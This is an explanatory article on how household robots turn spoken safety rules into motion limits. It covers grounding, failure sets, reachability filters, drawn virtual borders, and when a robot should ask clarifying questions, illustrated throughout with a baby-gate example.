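# How people state, confirm and correct a robot's safety constraints in language

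## Safety constraints in words and how a robot enforces them

A safety constraint is a rule about what a robot must not do while doing a task. For most of the history of robotics, these rules concerned physical quantities, such as clearance from a wall or force on a person's arm, and engineers set them in advance. Robots that share a home or workplace with people also need rules specific to that place, which often only the people there can supply.

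A cleaning robot's obstacle map shows a baby gate across a bedroom doorway as a low barrier that the robot can work right up against without touching. The map doesn't show that a child sleeps behind the gate. When a parent tells the robot "stay away from the baby gate", the parent adds a constraint that the robot couldn't get from a depth sensor.

The parent's rule is a *semantic constraint*, a safety rule that depends on what things are or mean to people, not only on their shape. Examples of violations in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A semantic constraint can also forbid empty space. For example, a robot arm may move through the air above a laptop while holding a dry sponge, but not while holding a cup of water.

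A *stated constraint* is a semantic constraint that a person gave the robot in words. An *inferred constraint* is one that the robot proposes itself, based on images, context or general knowledge. The proposal often comes from a *vision-language model*, a model trained on images and text that can find or describe what a phrase refers to in a picture. For example, such a model might identify the gate in a camera image and suggest keeping clear of it before the parent says anything.

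### From a sentence to a change of course

The parent's sentence goes through several translations before it controls the robot's wheels. Each can go wrong, and a person would have to correct each one differently.

Software first turns the sentence into a structured rule, a form with fixed fields. In the navigation system of Feng, Zhang and Bansal's *From Words to Safety* (2025), for example, a language model fills in the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and two speed limits. For the gate, the form might contain "keep out", "baby gate" and "one metre". This step can produce a *wrong rule*. It could turn "Be careful around the baby gate" into a speed limit when the parent meant that the robot should not go there at all.

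That form has no field for time, so the robot cannot record "until she wakes up" and gives the rule the *wrong duration*. Household rules often include times. For example, one home in *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between people and robots, allows no speakers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. A rule can also lapse too early. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that a restriction should stay in force, even when the task changes, until the robot has good evidence that the danger is over. A robot that drops the gate rule when it switches from vacuuming to fetching laundry has the duration wrong, even if it first recorded every field correctly. Duration is part of a rule's *scope*, which is the tasks, places, objects, people and times the rule applies to.

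*Temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about what must always, never or eventually happen, can pin such things down. "Never enter the gate zone" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathrm{in}(\text{gate zone})$$

which reads aloud as "always, the robot is not in the gate zone" (the G stands for "globally"). Linear temporal logic (LTL) handles the order of events, and signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities such as distance. Software can check a robot's every step against a formula like this, though people have a poor record at checking whether a formula means what they intended, as Siu, Leahy and Mann found in *STL* (2023).

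*Grounding* links the words of a rule to particular objects or regions that the robot perceives. Its typical failure is choosing the *wrong object*, such as the stair gate instead of the bedroom gate. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that had to grasp blocks in a prescribed order. When the instruction named a coloured "cube" but the object of that colour was a cylinder, the arm still grasped only the intended objects in 64% of runs, apparently going by colour. They note that whether it should have done so depends on what the user wants. This flexibility seems helpful with blocks, but if a parent has folded the gate away and the nearest match in view is a fireguard, the robot could apply the rule to the fireguard without telling anyone.

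Next, the software turns the located object into a *failure set*, the set of robot states that the constraints forbid. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisted race driving, writes it in the standard way as $\mathcal{F} = \{x : g(x) < 0\}$, where $x$ is the robot's state and $g$ is a safety margin that turns negative once the robot has failed. For the gate, $g(x)$ can be the distance between robot and gate minus one metre. The metre is a guess, because "stay away" contains no number and the software has to supply one. It can easily choose a *wrong distance*, such as 20 centimetres, which lets the motor wake the child, or three metres, which keeps the robot from ever cleaning the hallway.

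Many semantic constraints can't be expressed as a distance. For example, a robot can topple a vase by nudging the book next to it. One possible solution is to show a vision-language model the scene and ask whether the robot has broken the rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models this way on 250 images of violations and 250 harmless images. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations, and four of the eleven recognised fewer than 2%.

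The last part of the chain is the *safety filter*, a controller that replaces the robot's planned action if it would lead towards the failure set and otherwise lets it through. A moving robot cannot stop instantly, so the filter has to step in before the robot reaches the boundary. One method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes every state from which the robot can no longer avoid the failure set and rules those out too. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for its language-updated filter. Another method, the control barrier function, limits how fast the robot may approach the failure set. If the limit per second is a quarter of the remaining distance, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second from two metres away, at 0.1 metres per second from 40 centimetres, and not at all at the boundary.

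The last error, a *missing rule*, doesn't belong to any link in the chain because the rule never entered it. The parent mentioned the gate and forgot the stairs. A rule was also missing during the tests for *Butter-Bench* (2025), when a language model steered a wheeled robot down a flight of stairs. The model began to avoid stairs only after the team told it that the robot had wheels. A missing rule is probably the hardest of the five errors to notice, because the robot has nothing to display for a person to object to.

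### What the filter's guarantee covers

A mathematically proven filter at the end of the chain won't correct mistakes made earlier. The proof shows, roughly, that a robot that starts outside the failure set will stay outside it if the model of its motion is accurate. It does not show that the failure set matches what the parent meant. Santos and colleagues distinguish the failure set "in the human's mind" from the one the robot has inferred, and point out that conventional methods assume a perfectly specified set from the start. If the grounding step picks the fireguard when the parent meant the bedroom gate, the filter keeps the robot one metre from the fireguard, and the log records zero violations while the robot drives right alongside the gate.

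In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 translated English constraints into temporal logic, and a monitor blocked any action that would break the resulting formulas. In simulated household tasks, the agent obeyed its constraints in every run when experts had checked the formulas, but without that check it did so in only 84% of runs on a set of room-to-room navigation tasks and 94% on tasks with household objects. The monitor was the same in both conditions, so the gap comes from mistranslated rules. Both figures also overstate how well the approach works, because the simulator told the monitor where everything was. *SafeManip* (2026), a more recent benchmark that checks robot arms against temporal-logic rules, also depends on simulator data. Yang and colleagues relied on experts to check the formulas and left for future work a dialogue in which untrained users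 could confirm a constraint.

A correct rule about the right object can still be too narrow to prevent an accident. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps its distance from the pitcher, as the rule requires, but drags the pitcher off the table by the cord. Filters that learn to predict consequences from camera images can help a robot avoid more kinds of danger. However, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) acknowledge in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that such a filter protects only against outcomes its learned world model can predict.

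Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, sort the evidence for safety claims into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. In most of the systems here, the formal guarantee covers only the last step and everything before it rests on test results, so a claim that a robot "provably" respects a spoken rule needs qualifying. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a separate checker protects the robot only when its constraints are valid.

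### Two systems that infer their own constraints

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a semantic safety filter for a robot arm. The system builds a 3D map of the scene from roughly 50 to 200 depth images and labels each object. For each object, it queries a language model, GPT-4o, to determine whether the held item should avoid a position relative to that object (above, under or around it) and whether the arm should move with extra caution nearby. A further query determines whether the arm may tilt the held item. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are to keep the cup out of the space above the laptop, slow down near the laptop and keep the cup upright. The system then extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the arm's reach, wraps a smooth surface around it and treats the inside as forbidden.

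When people steered the arm by remote control with a cup of water in a scene containing a laptop and books, it broke a constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that enforced only geometric constraints. The semantic filter prevented all violations in this and every other scene, with every held object, but this result counts only violations of constraints that the system itself had generated. Brunke and colleagues checked those constraints against a list of more than 50 correct ones. Their method of asking one question at a time found 99% of the constraints on the list, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were on the list. Asking for all the constraints at once found 78%, and only 29% of those proposed were on the list. The filter enforces incorrect constraints as strictly as correct ones. They also adjusted the prompt until its accuracy on the validation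 data satisfied them, so accuracy may be lower in a new kitchen.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that does something similar for robots that drive or walk. CORE starts with only a broad instruction, such as "follow pedestrian social norms". A vision-language model examines the camera images and writes rules that combine an object with one of four spatial terms: on, near, around or between. For a wet-floor sign, it marks "around the sign" as unsafe, and for a row of traffic cones, it marks "between the cones". A second model finds the pixels that belong to each object, and the software widens that area for "around" or fills the gap for "between". It then projects the result onto a floor grid with 20-centimetre cells, which the filter uses to steer the robot.

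CORE behaved correctly in 95% of 60 simulated runs, half of which had a goal that would lead the robot somewhere it should not go. On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, it behaved correctly in 86.6% of 30 runs. Failures occurred when the model produced the wrong rule, produced the right rule too late, or when the region ended up in the wrong place; none came from enforcement. The model needed about four seconds per image, in which a robot moving at half a metre per second covers two metres. Some errors were overly cautious, and in one run on the real robot an overly strict rule blocked a harmless route. Ravichandran and colleagues extend the guarantee to perception with a bound under which 90% of trajectories stay safe, but the bound holds only if the detection rates they measured on 100 images also apply where the robot works.

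Neither system shows anyone the rules it inferred before enforcing them. In a *confirmation* step, the robot would show how it understood a constraint, and the user would accept or reject it. The user would then have to spot problems such as the arm's surplus rules or the walking robot's misplaced regions.

### Why infer, and why ask

The argument for having robots infer safety constraints is that people don't state all of them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) describes common-sense safety rules as hard to list exhaustively. For example, someone setting up a robot is unlikely to think of telling it not to put soft toys on a hot stove. Users may also be unaware of a hazard, as when a nurse sends a delivery robot to another ward without knowing about a spill there.

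CORE's tests seem to support this strongly. In one comparison, a language model wrote all the rules in advance without images of the site, and the robot avoided only 16.6% of the unsafe situations, against 93.3% for CORE. But that comparison shows the weakness of rules written without seeing the site. When the researchers supplied the correct rules in words, the robot succeeded in 98.3% of all runs, slightly more than the 95% it managed by inferring them, so stated constraints work well if someone knows the right ones.

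Some rules can only come from a person. Santos and colleagues call certain constraints "inherently personal". One of their examples is an expensive rug, which a standard obstacle map treats as floor. In another *LUDIUS* household, the robot may not handle the glass carafe and has to pour water from a plastic jug. General knowledge about carafes would not produce that rule. Sermanet and colleagues, whose method generates rules automatically, decline to recommend one universal set because rules need adapting to legal, cultural and administrative settings. They add that individuals differ over what they find desirable.

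Both arguments apply to the baby gate. A vision-language model could plausibly guess from one image that a small child lives here and that the robot should keep its distance. But it cannot tell from the hallway that the child naps until three, or that the child outgrew the gate last year and the parent, who now uses it to keep the dog in, wants the bedroom vacuumed.

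## Stating a constraint and turning it into a limit on motion

A parent who wants the robot to keep away from the gate will often say so while the robot is already driving. Before it reaches the gate, the robot has to work out which area of floor the sentence rules out and change its steering to stay out of that area. Santos and colleagues first described a way to do this in September 2024. Feng and colleagues extended it in November 2025 to rules about speed, clearance and passing underneath things.

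The researchers scripted the instructions in both studies, and neither study had users. The results therefore show how the systems handle an instruction but give no evidence about what people would choose to say.

### From a phrase to a patch of floor

The system of Santos and colleagues starts with an ordinary obstacle map as its first failure set. When the parent says "avoid the baby gate", an object detector called OWLv2 searches the current camera image for what the phrase describes and draws a rectangle around each match. The camera also measures depth, so the software can work out where the pixels inside each rectangle lie in the room and project them onto the floor. It ignores pixels beyond a set distance from the robot, because a rectangle usually includes some background, and background far behind the gate would otherwise be marked as an obstacle.

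The software then adds the new patch of floor to the old failure set:

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}^{\,t+1} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}^{\,t} \cup \mathrm{proj}\big(\phi(o^t, \ell^{0:t})\big)$$

Here $o^t$ is the current image, $\ell^{0:t}$ is everything the person has said so far, $\phi$ is the detector and proj is the projection onto the floor. The robot repeats this step as it drives, so the patch fills in as more of the gate comes into view. The formula only adds floor to the set, so it never removes a false detection or a rule that the parent no longer wants.

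The reachability filter uses a value function $V(s)$ to step in before the robot reaches the edge of the patch. For each position and heading $s$, $V(s)$ is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it steers as well as it can. The filter takes over the controls when $V(s)$ gets close to zero.

Santos and colleagues start each computation of $V$ from the previous value function, because computing it from scratch for every new sentence would take too long. A new patch by the bedroom door changes the values near that door but barely changes those in the kitchen, so most of the old values are still right. The detector and this computation run in the background, and the robot keeps driving under the old filter until the new one is ready.

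One experiment compared four robots in two simulated homes, one with a floor mat and weights in the corner of a living room and one with an expensive rug in a hallway. Two of the robots knew only the obstacle map, and the other two also received the spoken rule. Within each pair, one had a safety filter and the other had only a planner that tries to route around obstacles. The robots without the rule drove across the mat and the rug as if they were bare floor. Only the robot with both the rule and the filter obeyed the rule in both homes.

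In the living room, the robot that had the rule but no filter didn't find another route in time and collided with something. In the hallway, it slowed down, found no way round and drove over the rug anyway. Its planner treated the rule as a heavy penalty rather than a hard limit, and couldn't handle a constraint that appeared mid-drive. When judging a product, it therefore matters whether a spoken rule reaches the filter or only the route planner.

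A real wheeled robot given the instruction "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape" reached its goal in 26.2 seconds with the filter. With only the obstacle map, it cut through the taped area and took 17.6 seconds. Obeying the rule took about 50% more time, at least partly because the permitted route was longer. The paper records compliance as a yes or a no for each scene, so these tests show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

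### How the wording changes the region

Santos and colleagues also tested different phrases for the same intended area. In the living room, "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size. "Exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, because the detector marked most of the room. In the hallway, "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway" all produced areas close to the right size.

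Eight phrases in two rooms are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense. A rug has an edge that a detector can find, and adding "expensive" to the phrase doesn't change where that edge is. An exercise station is the part of a room where people exercise, and no visible edge marks where it ends. By the same logic, "the baby gate" should work better than "the nursery entrance" or "where the baby sleeps", though the last is closer to what the parent cares about.

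A forbidden area that is too large is also easier to notice than one that is too small. If the area is four times too large, the robot leaves half the hallway dirty, which the parent can see. If it is 17% too small, the robot's behaviour looks right until its route crosses the strip that was left out.

### From a sentence to a filled-in form

A rule like "go slowly" can't be represented as an area of floor. Feng and colleagues sort spoken rules into three classes and give each one a function $\ell(x)$ that falls as the robot gets closer to breaking the rule. In the formulas below, $d$ is the robot's distance from the object's area on the floor map, $v$ is its speed and $\omega$ is its turning rate.

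- Spatial exclusion constraints keep the robot out of a place, out from under something, or a set distance away, as in "keep 0.25 m away from cars". For these, $\ell = d$.
- Kinematic modulation constraints limit movement, as in "slow down on the carpet". For these, $\ell = \min(v_{\max} - v,\ \omega_{\max} - \omega)$.
- Abstract intent constraints are vague, as in "be extra careful near stairs", and the language model has to translate them into distances and speeds. For these, $\ell = \max\big(d,\ \min(v_{\max} - v,\ \omega_{\max} - \omega)\big)$.

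The language model, GPT-4o, receives the fields of the form, a description of what the robot can do and a few worked examples. It adds each completed form to a list of active rules. The list has a maximum length, so a designer has to make sure that adding a new rule can't remove an old one without warning.

An image model then finds the object by name, but its outlines are ragged. A second model draws clean outlines but can't search by name, so the software keeps the clean outlines that overlap enough with the region the first model found. These fit the object more tightly than a rectangle would. For each rule, the software builds a separate 3D model from many camera frames and flattens it into a floor map, so the gate stays on the map after the robot turns away from it.

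The combined failure set contains every state that breaks at least one rule:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{sem}} = \bigcup_i \mathcal{F}_i = \Big\{x : \min_i \big(\ell_i(x) - b_i\big) \le 0\Big\}$$

where $b_i$ is the buffer for rule $i$. The minimum means that whichever rule is closest to being broken governs the robot. "Stay away from the baby gate" might produce this form, with numbers chosen for illustration:

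| Field | "Stay away from the baby gate" | "Go slowly near the baby gate" |
|---|---|---|
| Type | spatial exclusion | slow zone |
| Object | baby gate | baby gate |
| Buffer | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Top speed | no limit | 0.2 m/s |
| Top turning rate | no limit | 0.5 rad/s |

Suppose the first rule is active and the robot is 2.3 metres from the gate. Its margin is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3 metres. If it is also 0.4 metres from a vase with a 0.25-metre buffer, its margin there is 0.15 metres, and this smaller margin is the one that limits its motion. At 0.8 metres from the gate, the margin would be −0.2 metres, so the robot would have broken the rule.

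The published speed formula contains no distance, so it limits speed everywhere. A slow zone around one object needs the third formula. With a maximum, the robot breaks the rule only if it is both too close and too fast. But the general formula subtracts the buffer from the speed margin as well as the distance. The speed margin can never exceed 0.2, so subtracting 1.0 always makes it negative, and the slow zone becomes a keep-out zone that the robot may not enter at any speed. Subtracting the buffer from the distance alone, as in $\max(d - b,\ v_{\max} - v)$, gives the rule the parent asked for. The code used in the experiments presumably does something similar, since the robots completed most of their slow-down tasks.

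To enforce the rules, the filter samples 50 possible sequences of control commands, simulates each a short way ahead and scores it by its least safe moment. It then searches again around the best sequence. If the planner's command leads to a good enough score, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot follows the safest sequence found. A second version looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's, which suits speed rules because the robot doesn't switch abruptly. The first version takes about 2 milliseconds per decision and the second about 10.

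This design has no value function to recompute when a rule changes, but it lacks the formal guarantee, because random sampling can miss a safe route and the simulation extends only a short way ahead. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little for a slow wheeled robot, which can stop within a few steps. That seems reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but it wouldn't apply to a robot that can topple.

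### How well the form worked

Feng and colleagues ran each instruction five times in simulated homes, gardens and public spaces, with a limit of 35 seconds per run. They gave every instruction at the start and assumed perfect sensors and perfect knowledge of the robot's position. The comparison filter accounted only for physical obstacles.

| Kind of rule | Runs | Obeyed the rule | Comparison filter obeyed | Ran out of time |
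|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area | 20 | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Move slowly near or on something | 30 | 93% | 17% | 3% |
| Two rules at once | 15 | 93% | 33% | 20% |
| Vague warning | 10 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The system rarely broke a rule, and most of its failures were timeouts in which the robot got stuck. It reached the goal without a violation in 92% of the "beneath" runs but only 60% of the runs with a vague warning ("be extra careful near stairs" or "fruits can fall from the trees"). Half of those timeouts happened because the system marked too large an area, and half because a filter kept overriding the planner even though a route existed.

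A robot that stops short of the gate and never finishes the hallway is safe in a narrow sense, but in a real home the parent would probably respond by switching the rule off. A simulation with a 35-second limit can't show this.

In the same tests, Feng and colleagues also combined their filter with the detector of Santos and colleagues, which draws rectangles around objects. On keep-out rules, this version obeyed in 70% of runs and timed out in 45%, because its forbidden areas were too big. It did fairly well on "beneath" rules, but only because projecting the rectangle around a table down to the floor happens to cover the space under the table too.

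In a cluttered office, a real robot was told "Don't go under the standing desk". With the newer system, it went around the desk and reached its goal. With the version that used rectangles, it timed out, and with only an obstacle map, it tried to take the shortcut underneath.

GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts. In the other eight it asked for clarification, so it never produced a wrong form without comment. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 12 instructions, each repeated five times, and the people who wrote them had also designed the form. An indirect instruction, such as a parent saying "mind the gate, she's only just gone off", is harder for the model to interpret.

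### Leaving out the form

In a newer approach, Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter for a robot arm. The filter takes camera images and the text of the constraint and scores each proposed movement directly, without first turning the constraint into a written rule. Changing the constraint requires only editing the text, not rebuilding a map or recomputing a value function.

In simulation, this filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs in a block-placing task, but it also cut task success from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the arm wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. The filter did respond to the words. When the planner steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the constraint named it and in 74% if it didn't. With objects that weren't used in the filter's training, collisions with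 the named one rose to 52%.

These results are far from good enough for a home. Even with better results, the rule would be hard to check, because this filter stores it only as a pattern of numbers inside a network. A parent could read and correct a form containing "baby gate" and "1.0 m".

### How far the robot travels before the rule applies

In the living-room scene, Santos and colleagues gave the instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the drive. Recomputing the filter took 3 seconds. The robot avoided the mat as long as the instruction came early enough for the update to finish in time. When the instruction came at 12 seconds, the robot could not stay out of the forbidden area completely, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

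For the gate, the distance that the robot needs when the parent finishes speaking is

$$D = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + b$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $T$ the time until the new filter takes effect, $a$ its braking rate and $b$ the buffer. At 0.5 m/s, a 3-second update means 1.5 metres of travel under the old filter. With brakes that slow the robot by 3 m/s every second, stopping adds only 4 centimetres. The one-metre buffer brings the total to about 2.5 metres. If the parent takes two seconds to say the sentence, the robot covers another metre, so the parent has to start speaking while the robot is still 3.5 metres away.

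Many hallways aren't much longer than that, and people are most likely to think of the rule when they see the robot heading for the gate. Late instructions are therefore probably the norm.

The remedy is for the robot to stop as soon as it recognises a safety instruction. It then needs only its stopping distance and the buffer, about one metre in total, and waits only three seconds before driving on under the new filter. Slowing to 0.1 m/s during the update brings the total to 1.3 metres, which may suit a robot that would block a doorway or cause some other problem by standing still. A faster computer would also help, but $T$ includes the time taken by the language model and the time until the camera finds the gate. If the gate is behind the robot when the parent speaks, the time to find it has no upper limit, so the robot should turn and look before it carries on.

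A robot may also already be inside the buffer when it receives the rule. Freezing would keep it where the parent doesn't want it. A better default is to leave by the quickest safe route, as the filter does at 12 seconds.

### Drawing the limit instead

People could restrict a robot's movements long before software could find "the baby gate" in an image. Owners of robot vacuums have laid magnetic strips on the floor, set up infrared beacons and sketched zones on the robot's map. A research group in Germany worked on more flexible versions, which it called virtual borders. Unlike the researchers who studied spoken rules, the group tested most of its versions on ordinary users.

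In the first version, described in *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (Sprute, Rasch and colleagues, 2017), a person leads the robot around with a cube that has a printed marker on each side. The robot's path becomes the border. Turning the cube to a different marker starts and ends the recording, and a final gesture shows which side of the border is off limits. The reported accuracy was 97.9%, but that figure included every cell of the map, even those nobody had tried to change. *This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) counted only the restricted area and reported an accuracy of 86.6% for the cube. Its new method replaced the cube with a laser pointer, whose spot the robot follows across the floor.

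Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *Virtual Borders*, then used a tablet with augmented reality. The user points the tablet at the floor to mark corners and sees the border drawn over the live camera picture. Fifteen people without robotics experience used each of the three methods to exclude a carpet measuring 2 by 1.25 metres. One practised user also drew ten different borders, five times with each method. Accuracy here means the area the drawn and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together.

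| Method | Accuracy, first-time users | Time, first-time users | Accuracy, practised user | Time, practised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker cube | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
| Augmented reality | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

On a carpet of this size, a border drawn only 16 centimetres too far out on every side would give an accuracy of about 68.5%. An error of that size matters if the robot is mopping right up to the carpet's edge, but much less for a one-metre buffer around a gate. The large difference is in time, because the tablet user doesn't have to wait for a slow robot to drive along the border.

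The group later tried to speed up drawing with the laser pointer by adding ceiling cameras, a display and spoken commands. In a study with 15 people, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019), *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, found that these additions made drawing 2.2 to 2.8 times faster. The spoken commands only switched between steps, and a hidden operator carried them out, so the study doesn't show how people state rules aloud. People completed 91.1% of their borders with either version. Every failure came from the step in which they indicated which side of the line to forbid, so even a correctly placed line could forbid the wrong area. This mistake was easy to make in one task, where the robot was supposed to clean a dirty corner and leave the rest of the room alone.

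The group's fullest comparison, *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace* (Sprute, 2020), compares a laser pointer and augmented reality on a tablet with sketching on the robot's map, the method closest to what many vacuum owners know. All 25 participants chose augmented reality as a method they preferred, while nine also chose the pointer and three the map. In a separate test of accuracy on the carpet, the pointer reached 77.3%, augmented reality 73.7% and sketching on the map 57.3%. Sprute attributes the map's weaker results to the difficulty of matching points on it to points in the room. One participant could not orient themselves on the map at all.

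That test also included a task similar to the baby gate example, closing off a room with a line 70 centimetres long. Accuracy with the tablet was 98.2%, since a short line across a doorway is hard to get wrong. But the line only keeps the robot out of the bedroom. To keep it a metre away from the gate on the hallway side, the parent has to draw a region around the gate.

None of these studies tested drawing against speaking, so the comparison has to be indirect. A sentence takes a few seconds to say, while a first-time user needs 40 seconds to draw a border with the best method. The area ratios reported by Santos and colleagues show the highest score a phrase could get on the accuracy measure used for drawn borders. A region 4.04 times the size of the true one can't score above 25%, even if it covers the true region completely, and a region 0.83 times the size can't score above 83%. A well-chosen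 phrase may therefore match a drawn border, while a vague one does much worse than any of the drawing methods.

A drawn border marks a place and needs no object, so it suits "the corner where the dog sleeps", while a spoken rule is tied to an object and should in principle still apply when the gate is moved to another doorway. Neither of the two systems for spoken rules demonstrates this, because one never removes old patches and the other assumes that nothing in the home moves. The most practical design probably combines drawing and speech. The parent names the gate, the tablet shows the region that the robot found, and the parent drags the region's edge to the right place.

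### Choosing words, distances and defaults

A parent gets the most reliable result by naming a thing with visible edges and saying what the robot must not do near it. "Don't go within a metre of the white baby gate by the bedroom" gives the type, object and buffer, and helps the robot tell that gate apart from the stair gate. Few people will talk like that without help, so an interface should offer examples or a short menu of verbs such as "keep out", "don't go under" and "slow down". The software can also catch the worst mistakes with a simple limit on the size of the region, which would flag a phrase about a single object that makes most of the room off limits, as "exercise station" did.

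Default buffers seem to get too little thought. A default of 25 centimetres is enough to prevent a bump, but limiting noise takes a metre or more, and "stay away" can express either concern. A larger buffer is not automatically safer, and it can block the robot's route. The filter of Feng and colleagues adds a margin of 25 centimetres for the robot's own radius, so with a one-metre buffer the robot's centre has to stay 1.25 metres from the gate. It also has to stay 25 centimetres from the opposite wall. The robot then can't use a hallway narrower than 1.5 metres, which rules out many hallways in homes. The software should test for this when the parent sets the rule and report which rooms the robot can no longer reach.

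Designers could also learn defaults from the regions that people mark, using *virtual borders* around similar objects as a starting point. Sprute built a system that learned from earlier borders to recommend new ones. But the size of a region can reflect a person's trust in the robot as well as the hazard. In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021), people marked no-go regions on a map, in augmented reality or with physical cones, and the size of the regions served as an indirect measure of trust. Someone who comes to trust the robot may want a smaller buffer after a month than the one they drew in the first week.

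A robot's speed is easier to predict when it uses a small fixed vocabulary of speed words than when it guesses what they mean each time. *NORM-Nav* (2026), a navigation system that takes instructions about behaviour, recognises three modes: quickly, slowly and normal. The parent can watch the robot drive slowly once and know how fast it will go the next time it is told to drive slowly.

"Careful" is harder because it doesn't say whether distance or speed matters. One reasonable policy is to apply the stricter reading at once, by keeping the robot out of the area, and ask the parent which they meant. This would be too strict as a permanent setting, since 40% of the runs with vague warnings ended in a timeout, but it does little harm for the few seconds until the parent answers.

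Some vague words don't fit the form at all. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the language model should turn "be quiet around the bed" into a distance or a speed limit. A delivery robot with noisy wheels may well be quieter when it drives slowly. But a vacuum cleaner's motor is about as loud at 0.2 m/s as at 0.5 m/s, so a slow zone around the baby gate would prolong the noise outside the bedroom door. The parent needs the robot to switch off its suction there, and the form has no field for that.

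## When and what the robot should ask

Homes with a small child often have two gates, one at the bedroom door and one at the top of the stairs. If a parent there says "stay away from the baby gate", the robot can pick the likelier gate, ask which one the parent means, or keep away from both. People tire of questions, so a designer needs a way to tell when asking is worth the interruption.

### Three reasons to ask

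The most studied reason for a robot to ask a question is that a phrase fits several objects, as "the baby gate" does in a home with two, but the robot doesn't need to ask in every such case. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calls an instruction ambiguous only if its possible readings lead to different actions. It excludes choices between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. By that standard, a robot vacuum that never goes upstairs doesn't need to ask which of two upstairs gates the parent meant.

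A rule can also conflict with the task or with another rule. The parent who wants the robot to keep away from the bedroom gate may later send it to fetch laundry from the bedroom. Only the parent can say which instruction takes priority. A better object detector wouldn't help, because the robot may have understood both instructions correctly.

Finally, the rule may lack a distance or an end time. The software can fill in a default, and it needs to ask only if the choice between plausible values would change what the robot does. For example, if today's route never comes within three metres of the gate, the software doesn't need to ask whether the buffer is half a metre or one metre.

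### The price of a question

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's best reading is right, $L$ the loss if it guards the wrong gate, and $c$ the cost of a question in the same units. If the robot acts on its best reading, its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, and the parent answers promptly and correctly, it pays only $c$. So it should ask when

$$c < (1-p)\,L$$

Suppose that guarding the wrong gate carries a loss of 10 and asking a question carries a loss of 1. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bedroom gate being the right one, the expected loss of acting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it should ask. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should act. The threshold between asking and acting is 0.9. If guarding the wrong gate carries a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99.

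Only the ratio of the two penalties matters. Setting them at 10 and 1 means that the designer would accept up to ten questions to prevent one wrongly guarded gate. That is a judgement about the household, and it can't be derived from data about the detector.

Derner works out a fuller version in which the robot can also refuse. He assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 to carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. With these penalties, a robot that is unsure whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous should carry it out once it is 83% sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, the robot has to be almost 95% sure that it is clear.

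The simple rule assumes that the robot always guards the right gate after asking. If it still guards the wrong one in a share $e$ of cases, asking is worthwhile only when $c + eL < (1-p)L$. In the example with a probability of 0.8, an error rate of 10% is enough to cancel the benefit, because both sides of the inequality then equal 2. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, likewise advise counting the errors of any check on a language model's output before deciding that the check is worthwhile.

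### Guarding both gates

When a safety rule is ambiguous, the robot can obey both readings at once, which most tasks don't allow. If it is told to avoid "the baby gate" and there are two gates, it can avoid both, whereas a robot told to fetch "that cup" has to choose one. If $\mathcal{F}_1$ and $\mathcal{F}_2$ are the failure sets for the two readings, the robot treats $\mathcal{F}_1 \cup \mathcal{F}_2$ as its failure set and so stays outside both. When a rule leaves out a number, the robot can similarly use the largest plausible distance, the lowest plausible speed limit or the latest plausible end time.

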